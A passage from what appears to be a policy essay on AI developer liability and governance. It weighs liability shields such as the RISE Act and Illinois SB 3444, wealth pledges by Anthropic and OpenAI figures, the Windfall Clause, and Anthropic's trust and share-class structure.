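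In 1880 an English judge gave the classic answer to the argument from benefits, which is that if a dangerous machine can't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that liability also affects many smaller decisions, such as whether a model will tell a parent how much of a common medicine is safe. Shavell, like Weil, would use subsidies to account for the benefits to others. But a subsidy could change these smaller decisions only by rewarding particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create such a subsidy.

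### Small companies, open models and foreign rivals

A $100 million judgment would bankrupt a start-up with $50 million, but it would cost Anthropic less than 0.1 percent of the money it held in June 2026. Legal fees also weigh more heavily on small companies. Open-ended liability therefore favours the richest developers in ordinary accidents. The effect reverses for catastrophes, because the start-up can lose only $50 million while Anthropic could lose more than $130 billion.

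Developers that publish their models' weights have more reason to worry about liability, because they may earn nothing from a download, can't see what people do with the model and can't take it back. Published weights let independent researchers study a model's safety and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. Ramakrishnan thinks that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers.

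Opponents of liability can also point to foreign competition. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half. If an American developer then withheld those abilities for fear of lawsuits, law-abiding customers would lose them and criminals would download the Chinese version. This argument is good when rivals already give the abilities away, but poor when only the leading developer's model poses the danger, since holding that model back protects people until rivals catch up.

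### Four ways to limit what developers owe

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions, such as publishing its test results. A cap on damages leaves the company liable but limits the amount, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. Federal law can override state liability rules. A company can also limit its liability by contract.

A liability cap higher than what the company owns changes little, because the company could not pay more anyway. A lower cap makes the company less careful. The developer in the earlier example, which has $130 billion, would spend up to $1.3 billion to halve a 2 percent risk of disaster. If the law capped its liability at $10 billion, it would spend only up to $100 million.

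Business software contracts often limit what the seller owes to the fees for the previous year. A hospital that paid $2 million in that year for an AI system could then recover at most $2 million from the developer, even if a fault cost the hospital $50 million. This limit doesn't bind the hospital's patients, because they never signed the contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. The developer can make the hospital promise to reimburse it for patients' claims, but the promise is worth no more than the hospital can pay. Contracts therefore give developers little protection after a catastrophe, when most of the victims have no contract with them.

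### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It was the first stand-alone bill in Congress to offer AI developers a liability shield in exchange for transparency, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

The shield would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish:

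- a model card, which describes the sources of the training data, the test results and the model's limitations
- the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape its behaviour, including any that users can't see
- a clear account, for professionals, of the product's known failures and proper uses

Under the bill, the developer could black out trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, and it would lose its protection from liability for any later harm that a missed update caused. The bill would protect negligent developers, but not those that were reckless or committed fraud. If a doctor gave a patient a fatal dose on an AI system's advice, the family could sue the doctor but not a negligent developer that had met the bill's conditions.

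Lummis's office defended the bill in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), arguing that it "doesn’t create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would still have to check the system's output. Relying on that check is reasonable for mistakes a competent doctor would notice. A doctor is unlikely to notice a fault that harms one patient in 10,000, but a developer with millions of users might.

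The bill would partly solve the problem Ramakrishnan identified, in which developers avoid studying their own models because victims' lawyers could use the results. A developer that found a fault could publish it and keep its protection. But it would have less reason to look for faults, since the duty to update begins only when the developer finds one.

Lummis found no co-sponsors, and by April 2026 the bill had not advanced past introduction, according to AIP's page on the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027. Even if it passed, it would not affect a lawsuit by strangers after a cyberattack or a pandemic.

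### The Illinois bill

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham proposed a liability shield for AI catastrophes in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

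A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. It would not need to publish either document if it expected the model to be much like one it had already evaluated. The developer would largely choose the standard it had to meet, as under California's SB 53.

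The Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability at almost the same thresholds where SB 3444 would have removed liability. Under SB 3444, if a developer's carelessness had led a model to cause 99 deaths, the damages would have been about $1.4 billion at the official value of a life. If one more person had died, a developer that had met the bill's conditions would have owed nothing.

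OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", though the bill would have protected Anthropic too. Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits of developers' safety plans, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

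Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. It missed its last deadline on May 22, 2026 and went back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires yearly safety audits by independent organisations (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

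### Federal law over state law

Most American liability law is state law, but Congress could limit lawsuits in every state with a single statute, which lawyers call pre-emption. Technology companies want it mainly to replace differing state regulations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group assumed that pre-emption would speed up AI adoption, and nearly all of the $600 billion is the extra tax revenue that would result. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues more persuasively in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that conflicting rules cost small businesses the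 most and may drive some services out of certain states.

Congress has not passed such a law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* describes the ban on penalties as something like a liability shield. The law firm Alston & Bird finds the ban's reach unclear. It might cover only fines, or it might also stop victims from suing for damages. Under the framework, states could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection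 laws.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, is narrower. It would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but it would preserve generally applicable laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Negligence suits against developers would therefore probably survive. The bill would shield the licensed organisations that assess developers. Under its text (U.S. House of Representatives), victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few assessors would accept the work if one mistake could make them liable for a trillion-dollar disaster, but the shield also removes a reason to be thorough.

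Democrats are about to take control of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. She may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that another House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers. A broad federal shield now looks unlikely, though President Trump could veto bills that increase liability.

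### Vaccines and small aircraft

Congress has shielded other industries when lawsuits threatened to close them. In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of whooping cough vaccine over injuries to their children, and several companies stopped making it. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sent most claims to a federal compensation programme, where families don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The awards have passed $5 billion and are funded by a vaccine tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the dose prevents. The award for a death is $250,000, less than 2 percent of the federal government's official value of a life.

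Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that the liability shield revived the vaccine market. Research flourished, companies brought out new vaccines and prices partly stabilised.

American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, some over planes that were decades old, although a weak economy and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, resumed production within about two years. Shipments recovered to around 2,800 in 2000, helped by a stronger economy, but stayed far below their earlier peak.

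| Shield | What the company no longer pays for | What it does in return | Who pays victims instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, 1986 | Most vaccine injuries | Sells only federally licensed vaccines, which carry the tax | A federal fund |
| Small aircraft, 1994 | Most accidents after 18 years | Gets federal certification and stays liable for 18 years | No fund |
| RISE Act (proposed) | Negligent errors in professional use | Publishes documents | The professional, if at fault |
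| SB 3444 (failed) | Catastrophes it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Publishes documents and follows its own protocol | No fund |

Vaccines and aircraft already needed federal approval before sale, so their makers still had to satisfy a regulator after Congress limited lawsuits against them. Neither AI bill requires such approval. The limit on aircraft lawsuits also begins only after 18 years, which gives faults in a design time to appear. Any AI model would be long obsolete by then.

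A compensation fund would be a fairer exchange for limited liability than publishing documents, but it would have to be very large. Even at the vaccine programme's rate of $250,000 per death, compensation for a million deaths would cost $250 billion, more than Anthropic held after its share sale.

### What victims would lose

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may protect companies that comply with safety regulations, but they urge caution. Courts normally treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability, which gives companies a reason to take precautions that the regulations don't mention. Lawsuits can also make up for weak regulation, and regulation is still weak where fines are small. The White House's plan would override state rules on AI development without creating a new federal regulator. If the plan also blocked victims' lawsuits, developers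 would have even less reason to be careful.

SB 3444 would have applied from $1 billion of damage, and Anthropic could pay more than a hundred times that. If Anthropic's carelessness caused a $20 billion disaster, it could compensate every victim for their losses under ordinary negligence law. Under SB 3444, it could have kept the money as long as it had followed its own protocol and had not been reckless. Supporters of a shield could answer that liability does little to prevent the largest disasters, because no developer could pay for them, but that argument doesn't apply to a disaster of this size.

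## The case for giving the wealth away

A wealth pledge is a public promise by a founder, employee or company to give away shares or money made from AI. Supporters of these pledges focus on the gains from AI, whereas lawsuits, even those that no statute limits, make a developer pay only for harm it has caused. The money can be given without anyone having to prove fault or wait for an accident, and people connected with Anthropic have promised far more than any insurer would pay out.

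### Why the people who gain might owe something

The best-known case for giving the wealth away comes from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns that AI could create personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and give their owners too much political influence. He fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

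Amodei's moral argument is that successful people owe something to the society that helped them succeed. Rockefeller and Carnegie felt this obligation, he writes, but many of today's rich do not. He is particularly critical of technology executives who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He points out that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against AIDS abroad, have saved tens of millions of lives.

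He doesn't offer giving as a substitute for government. He also supports progressive taxation, according to Fortune (2026), and thinks AI's risks will require some rules that bind every company.

The argument for giving the wealth away is about fair shares, so it would apply even to a company whose AI never hurt anyone. The people a developer endangers have a separate claim, just as a factory owner who builds a library for his town still owes damages to the worker whose hand was crushed in his machine.

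### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the initial public offering price of $83 a share, this was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them, as Dagens PS notes in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, so a founder who backed out would not be breaking the law.

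Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna made a firmer commitment. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares, which they intend to give away, into a nonprofit, so they no longer own them.

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged to donate shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee donates and one for each share a newer employee donates. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30, 2026. TechCrunch put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion, as UA.News reports in *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company owes its match only when employees donate the shares they pledged.

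In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5 percent of its shares. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The first such rise would come at $124.50 a share. The fund could support nonprofits or pay people directly, but Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

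The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have not left Anthropic's control. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that the announcement left out who would govern the fund, who could receive its money and when it would pay. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, which is 0.25% of the fund's estimated value of $80 billion.

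OpenAI has made its largest promise through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation's stake was about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. It can also receive more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks, but set no deadline. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits, and in March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

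| Promise | Approximate value | What holds the giver to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' 80% | $112 billion at $83 a share | Reputation |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $23 billion | Mainly reputation |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion | The terms of the scheme, once employees give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at about $95 a share | Anthropic's own board |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion in October 2025 | Charity law |

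At $83 a share, the four Anthropic promises total roughly $250 billion, slightly more than the $239 billion the company held after its share sale. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is the most secure of the five because charity law restricts how it can use its assets. But American private foundations must normally distribute only about 5 percent of their assets a year, and at that rate $130 billion would produce $6.5 billion in annual grants.

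### How well earlier donors kept their word

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 individuals and couples have signed.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, examined the signers' record in its 2025 report *The Giving Pledge at 15*. It found that of the 22 American signers who had died, only eight had given away at least half of their wealth. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had met the target while still alive. Thirty-two of the 57 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166 percent after inflation.

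The organisation behind the pledge called the report misleading. Living signers have not broken their promise, since they may still leave the money in their wills. But the figure of eight out of 22 is harder to excuse. The institute also found that most of the donations went to the signers' own foundations, which can hold the money for decades.

Many signers got richer because their fortunes grew faster than they gave them away. Someone who earns 10 percent a year on investments and then gives away 5 percent of the total each year will be almost twice as rich after 15 years. AI founders would need to give much faster than that if their shares rise as quickly as they hope.

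Anthropic's donors may give sooner than earlier technology billionaires did. Those billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies went public, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, but Anthropic had a donation scheme before its shares were listed. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that the sense of danger and promise around AI should make these donors feel more urgency. He also said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

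Even willing donors may struggle to spend so much well. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, about 6 percent of what Americans gave to charity in 2024. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. Recipients need mobile phones to get the money, so part of that work has been arranging a larger supply of phones.

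### The Windfall Clause

A contract would be harder to abandon than a pledge. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed that AI companies sign such a contract before they became enormously profitable. A company would promise to donate a share of any profits large enough to make up a substantial part of world economic output.

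Promising early to give away very large profits should cost companies little, because most will never earn that much. Companies can also agree on a fair division more easily before anyone knows which of them will win. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American corporate law would allow directors to make such a promise and that courts could enforce it.

Suppose the contract works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher profits. The company gives nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent. With world output at $120 trillion, it would owe the following:

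| Annual profit | Share of world output | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | nothing |
| $1 trillion | 0.83% | $8.8 billion |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $250.8 billion |

Anthropic would currently owe nothing. Its revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, which would be far below the first threshold even if all of it were profit.

OpenAI once had a rule with a similar purpose. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The 2025 reorganisation removed the cap before it had cost investors anything, but it gave the nonprofit ordinary shares, which were more immediately valuable than its claim on returns above the cap.

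A Windfall Clause is also a weak remedy for catastrophe because it takes a share of profits, and a company that has just caused a $5 trillion disaster is unlikely to have any.

### Why the gift shrinks in a disaster

A gift of shares has the same problem. It loses value when things go wrong, which is when insurance would pay out. If a disaster cuts Anthropic's share price by 90 percent, a fund worth $80 billion falls to $8 billion. It would then cover 0.16 percent of a $5 trillion loss instead of 1.6 percent.

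The disaster need not be Anthropic's fault, since an incident at any frontier developer could turn the public against all of them.

Share prices can also fall sharply without a disaster. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026 and soon fell during a wider technology sell-off, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. They closed at $81.91 on November 24 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The table shows how this affected the fund's roughly 850 million shares.

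| Moment | Share price | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Opening on November 19 | $111.50 | $94.8 billion |
| TechCrunch's estimate | about $95 | about $80 billion |
| Close on November 24 | $81.91 | $69.6 billion |
| Hypothetical disaster, 90% below $95 | $9.50 | about $8 billion |

The fund lost about $25 billion on paper in five days, more than the $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could cover for a single developer.

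Selling shares early would help. Let *V* be the value of a gift, *s* the fraction that the fund has already sold and put into safe assets, and *d* the fall in the share price. After a disaster the fund has

*V × [s + (1 – s)(1 – d)]*

If the fund had sold half of its $80 billion in shares and the price then fell by 90 percent, it would have $44 billion instead of $8 billion. But selling tens of billions of dollars of shares quickly would push the price down, and the fund would give up any later growth on what it sold.

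Anthropic's founders have barely started to sell their shares. The day after the listing, Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than 3.37 million shares, worth over $280 million, or around 1.4 percent of a $20 billion stake. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The value of nearly everything they have promised to give away therefore depends on Anthropic's share price.

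The same feature is an advantage if AI takes people's jobs while making its developers rich. If Anthropic's shares rose to $166, twice the offering price, and the board added the extra 2 percent, the fund would be worth about $198 billion. Divided among ten million displaced workers, that would be nearly $20,000 each, compared with $8,000 each from an $80 billion fund. A one-off payment of that size would help someone retrain but could not replace a salary. For this danger, at least, the money would grow with the need, provided that Anthropic rather than a rival earned the profits.

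### What the money can and cannot do

Donors can best protect against catastrophe by spending the money before one happens. They can pay for research on controlling AI systems, independent tests of models, or defences such as early detection of new pathogens. A regulator that cost $1 billion a year could run for 80 years on $80 billion. But a charity can't enter a developer's offices or block a release, however much money it has.

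Funding testers from AI fortunes can also compromise their independence. Sacks already makes a similar complaint about METR. An evaluator whose endowment consisted of Anthropic shares would lose money by publishing bad news about Anthropic. Donors could avoid this by selling the shares before donating and letting someone else choose the evaluators.

Victims have no right to any of this money. A family bereaved by an AI-enabled attack could ask Anthropic's fund for help, but the fund could refuse and give the money to a museum instead. The American vaccine programme, by contrast, must pay families who meet its conditions. Because Anthropic owns the fund, a court might let victims claim money from it, but the fund holds mostly Anthropic shares, which would be worth little if the company went bankrupt.

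Giving the wealth away also doesn't obtain anyone's consent to the risk, since a person who refused their share would be in as much danger as before. The payment would also be far too small. Shared among 8 billion people, $80 billion comes to $10 each, which at the official US value of a life compensates for a 0.7-in-a-million chance of death. Evan Hubinger estimates the chance of death from AI at more than 10 percent.

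### Can doing good make up for a risk?

Someone who cares only about the total outcome might accept a gift as a fair exchange for a risk. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, has estimated that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000. At that cost, $80 billion would save 16 million people, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.2 percent chance of killing everyone alive today. The gift would therefore far outweigh a one-in-a-million risk but fall far short of outweighing a 10 percent risk. The break-even risk would be lower in practice, because lives become more expensive to save once donors have paid for the cheapest programmes. It would be lower still if the loss of all future generations counted.

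Most people don't think giving money away can offset a clear wrong. A man who murders his neighbour and then donates enough to save ten strangers is still a murderer. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in his 2017 essay *Axiology, Morality, Law* that people can offset an act that merely makes the world somewhat worse, but not one that breaks a basic moral rule. On this view, the disagreement over AI is about whether exposing billions of people to a small chance of death is more like driving a car or firing a gun into a crowd.

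Offsetting looks better when it cancels the same harm the person would otherwise cause. The philosopher John Broome argued in his 2012 book *Climate Matters* that someone who emits carbon dioxide and pays to keep an equal amount out of the air does no harm through their emissions, because the two amounts cancel before anyone suffers. The murderer's donation, by contrast, does not undo his neighbour's death.

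Risks are harder to offset than greenhouse gas emissions. In their 2022 article *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity considered pairs of actions in which one adds a risk and the other removes an equal one, and concluded that such pairs are only sometimes permissible. If a driver speeds past one school every morning and pays for a crossing guard at another, the expected number of injuries may not change, but the children at the first school are in more danger and get nothing in return.

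That difficulty does not arise for an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the people a developer endangers are the same people it would protect by reducing the danger from other sources. If a new model raised the chance of a deadly pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer paid for defences that lowered it by 0.1 points, nobody would be worse off. This works only if nobody else would have built the defences and someone measures both changes in risk. Weil's juries would struggle to measure them, and a developer that did so itself would have a conflict of interest.

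A donation to fight malaria can't justify releasing a dangerous model, however many lives it saves. Paying to reduce the same danger could justify some of the risk, if an independent body confirmed the reduction. Hansson's test allows a risk only within a fair system that benefits the people exposed. A developer that shared its wealth with everyone it endangered would come closer to passing than one that kept the money, but the system that imposed the risk would still have to be fair.

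### Who chooses, what grows and who stays quiet

Critics of large-scale philanthropy often say that it lets a few rich people decide which problems matter. Much of Anthropic's money will probably go to AI safety and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar. Dagens PS reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, a group with roots in that movement. The movement's causes include global health and the welfare of wild animals, which few voters would make top priorities for public spending.

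Donors could answer this by giving cash and letting the recipients choose. Elon Musk recommended that Anthropic give its shares "directly to the public". Each of about 340 million Americans would get two and a half shares, worth $205 at the November 24 closing price. A tax would also let the public choose, but only the American public, which would probably spend most of the money at home. Philanthropists can help people in poor countries who share AI's risks but have no vote in the United States.

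The amount Anthropic's fund can give also depends on the company's growth. If the share price rose by half from $83 and the board added the extra 2 percent, the fund would grow from about $71 billion to $148 billion. Its value could jump at each threshold. At $120 a share, the fund would hold 5 percent of the company and be worth $102 billion, but at $124.50 it could be worth $46 billion more. A manager considering a safety delay that might keep the price just below the threshold would know that the delay could cost charity tens of billions of dollars.

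Founders who give away 80 percent of their gains have less selfish reason to hurry. If a rushed release added $1 billion to a founder's gains, he would keep only $200 million. But the other $800 million would go to causes he believes in, and he may find that a better reason to rush than making money for himself. Investors already push for growth, so the pledges probably add only a little pressure. Anthropic could reduce that added pressure by promising the fund a fixed sum in dollars, or by having the board add shares gradually as the price rises.

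Corporate giving may also soften demands for regulation. *Hall of Mirrors*, a 2021 paper by the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, examines comments on proposed American federal rules. Nonprofits that had recently received money from a company's foundation were more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and their comments tended to resemble the company's. This doesn't prove that the donations changed the comments, since companies may give to groups that already agree with them, but the timing suggests that the money had some influence.

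Anthropic has started giving widely, including a $50 million donation to San Francisco in November 2026. Its Claude Corps programme pays fellows to work at nonprofits and offers at least 400 of those nonprofits $10,000 each and free use of its models, according to Fortune (2026). A small charity that relies on such help may hesitate to criticise the company.

Amodei has not asked for weaker rules in return, and his November plan would let the government block his company's models, so it is hard to accuse Anthropic of using charity to avoid regulation altogether. But the company can still use its money to influence which regulations pass. The ban on political giving covers only the fund's shares, and Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy. The people exposed to the risk have no comparable fund.

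## The case for changing who controls the company

Giving away money made from AI does not change who decides when a model is safe to release. A founder who has promised 80 percent of his shares to charity still makes that decision, and the rest of his fortune depends on it. Supporters of a different structure want that decision made by people who gain nothing from releasing a model early.

A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes before her, and the same reasoning applies to decisions about releasing AI models. Suppose that delaying a model would lower Anthropic's share price by 5 percent. A founder with a $20 billion stake would lose $1 billion on paper, and an engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000. A trustee who owned no shares would lose nothing. She might still decide wrongly, but not to protect her own money.

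Giving trustees control over the company could help with the disasters that liability deters least, because trustees can consider the whole loss even when it is more than the company could ever pay. But they have no financial reason to do so, so they have to care about the loss for other reasons.

After OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive in 2023, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School drew five lessons from the episode in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). One was that a company serious about its social purpose must "constrain the power of both investors and executives", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

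### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

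The statute does not specify how much weight each of these interests should get. A board could give up $3 billion in revenue to avoid a small chance of mass death, or release the model at once because it would help sick people sooner, and call either decision balanced. A court will accept the decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, even if the shares are worth $20 billion.

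Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, $2 million worth was about 24,400 shares at the closing price on November 24, 2026, while 2 percent of the company was worth about $28 billion at the offering price. Its listing therefore made such a suit possible for many more people. But somebody injured by an AI system can't sue the directors for failing to weigh her interests, because they owe her no duty under the balancing rule. She would have to sue the company for negligence or under some other ordinary rule.

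Directors who get the balance wrong will rarely pay damages either. Unless the company's charter says otherwise, Delaware law does not treat an honest failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty, and most charters excuse directors from paying damages for lesser faults.

Public benefit corporation law is more useful to a board that already wants to be careful. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed worth that its directors could hardly refuse, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered his suitability. They can similarly delay a profitable model without breaching their duty to shareholders.

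OpenAI and Anthropic have given their boards unusually wide discretion to counter the pressure for profit, according to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*. But a careless board has the same discretion as a careful one, so whether a board uses it well depends greatly on who chooses the directors.

### Who votes for what at Anthropic

Some reporters covering Anthropic's share sale wrote that its founders control the company, while others wrote that an independent trust does. Their accounts differ because the founders and the trust control different votes. The table draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and on International Business Times.

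| Share class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
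| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

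Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Because of this exception, the filing says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove four directors, and NPR's report that it appoints four is only roughly right.

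Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over its board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to Reuters. The trust's power thus lets an executive help decide whom the trust can appoint. Neither the trust nor the founders can fill a majority of the board seats alone.

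Anthropic's first draft of the prospectus did not include the founders' share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

The founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly 10 percent of the company. If they gave away 80 percent of those shares, as they have pledged, they would own about 2 percent of the company and gain less from haste, but they would still control 50.1 percent of the general votes.

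The founders' control ends only after most of them leave. If fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. Their special share and the employees' Class E shares then disappear. Lichtenberg mentions only the 90 days, but the whole process takes about a year and a half. Afterwards, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third would face election each year. The trust's share has no expiry date.

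According to thezvi, employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity, so someone who had pledged a million shares would have far more say than someone who had pledged a thousand. These votes don't affect ordinary elections, but they could affect whether the trust survives.

### How the trust could end

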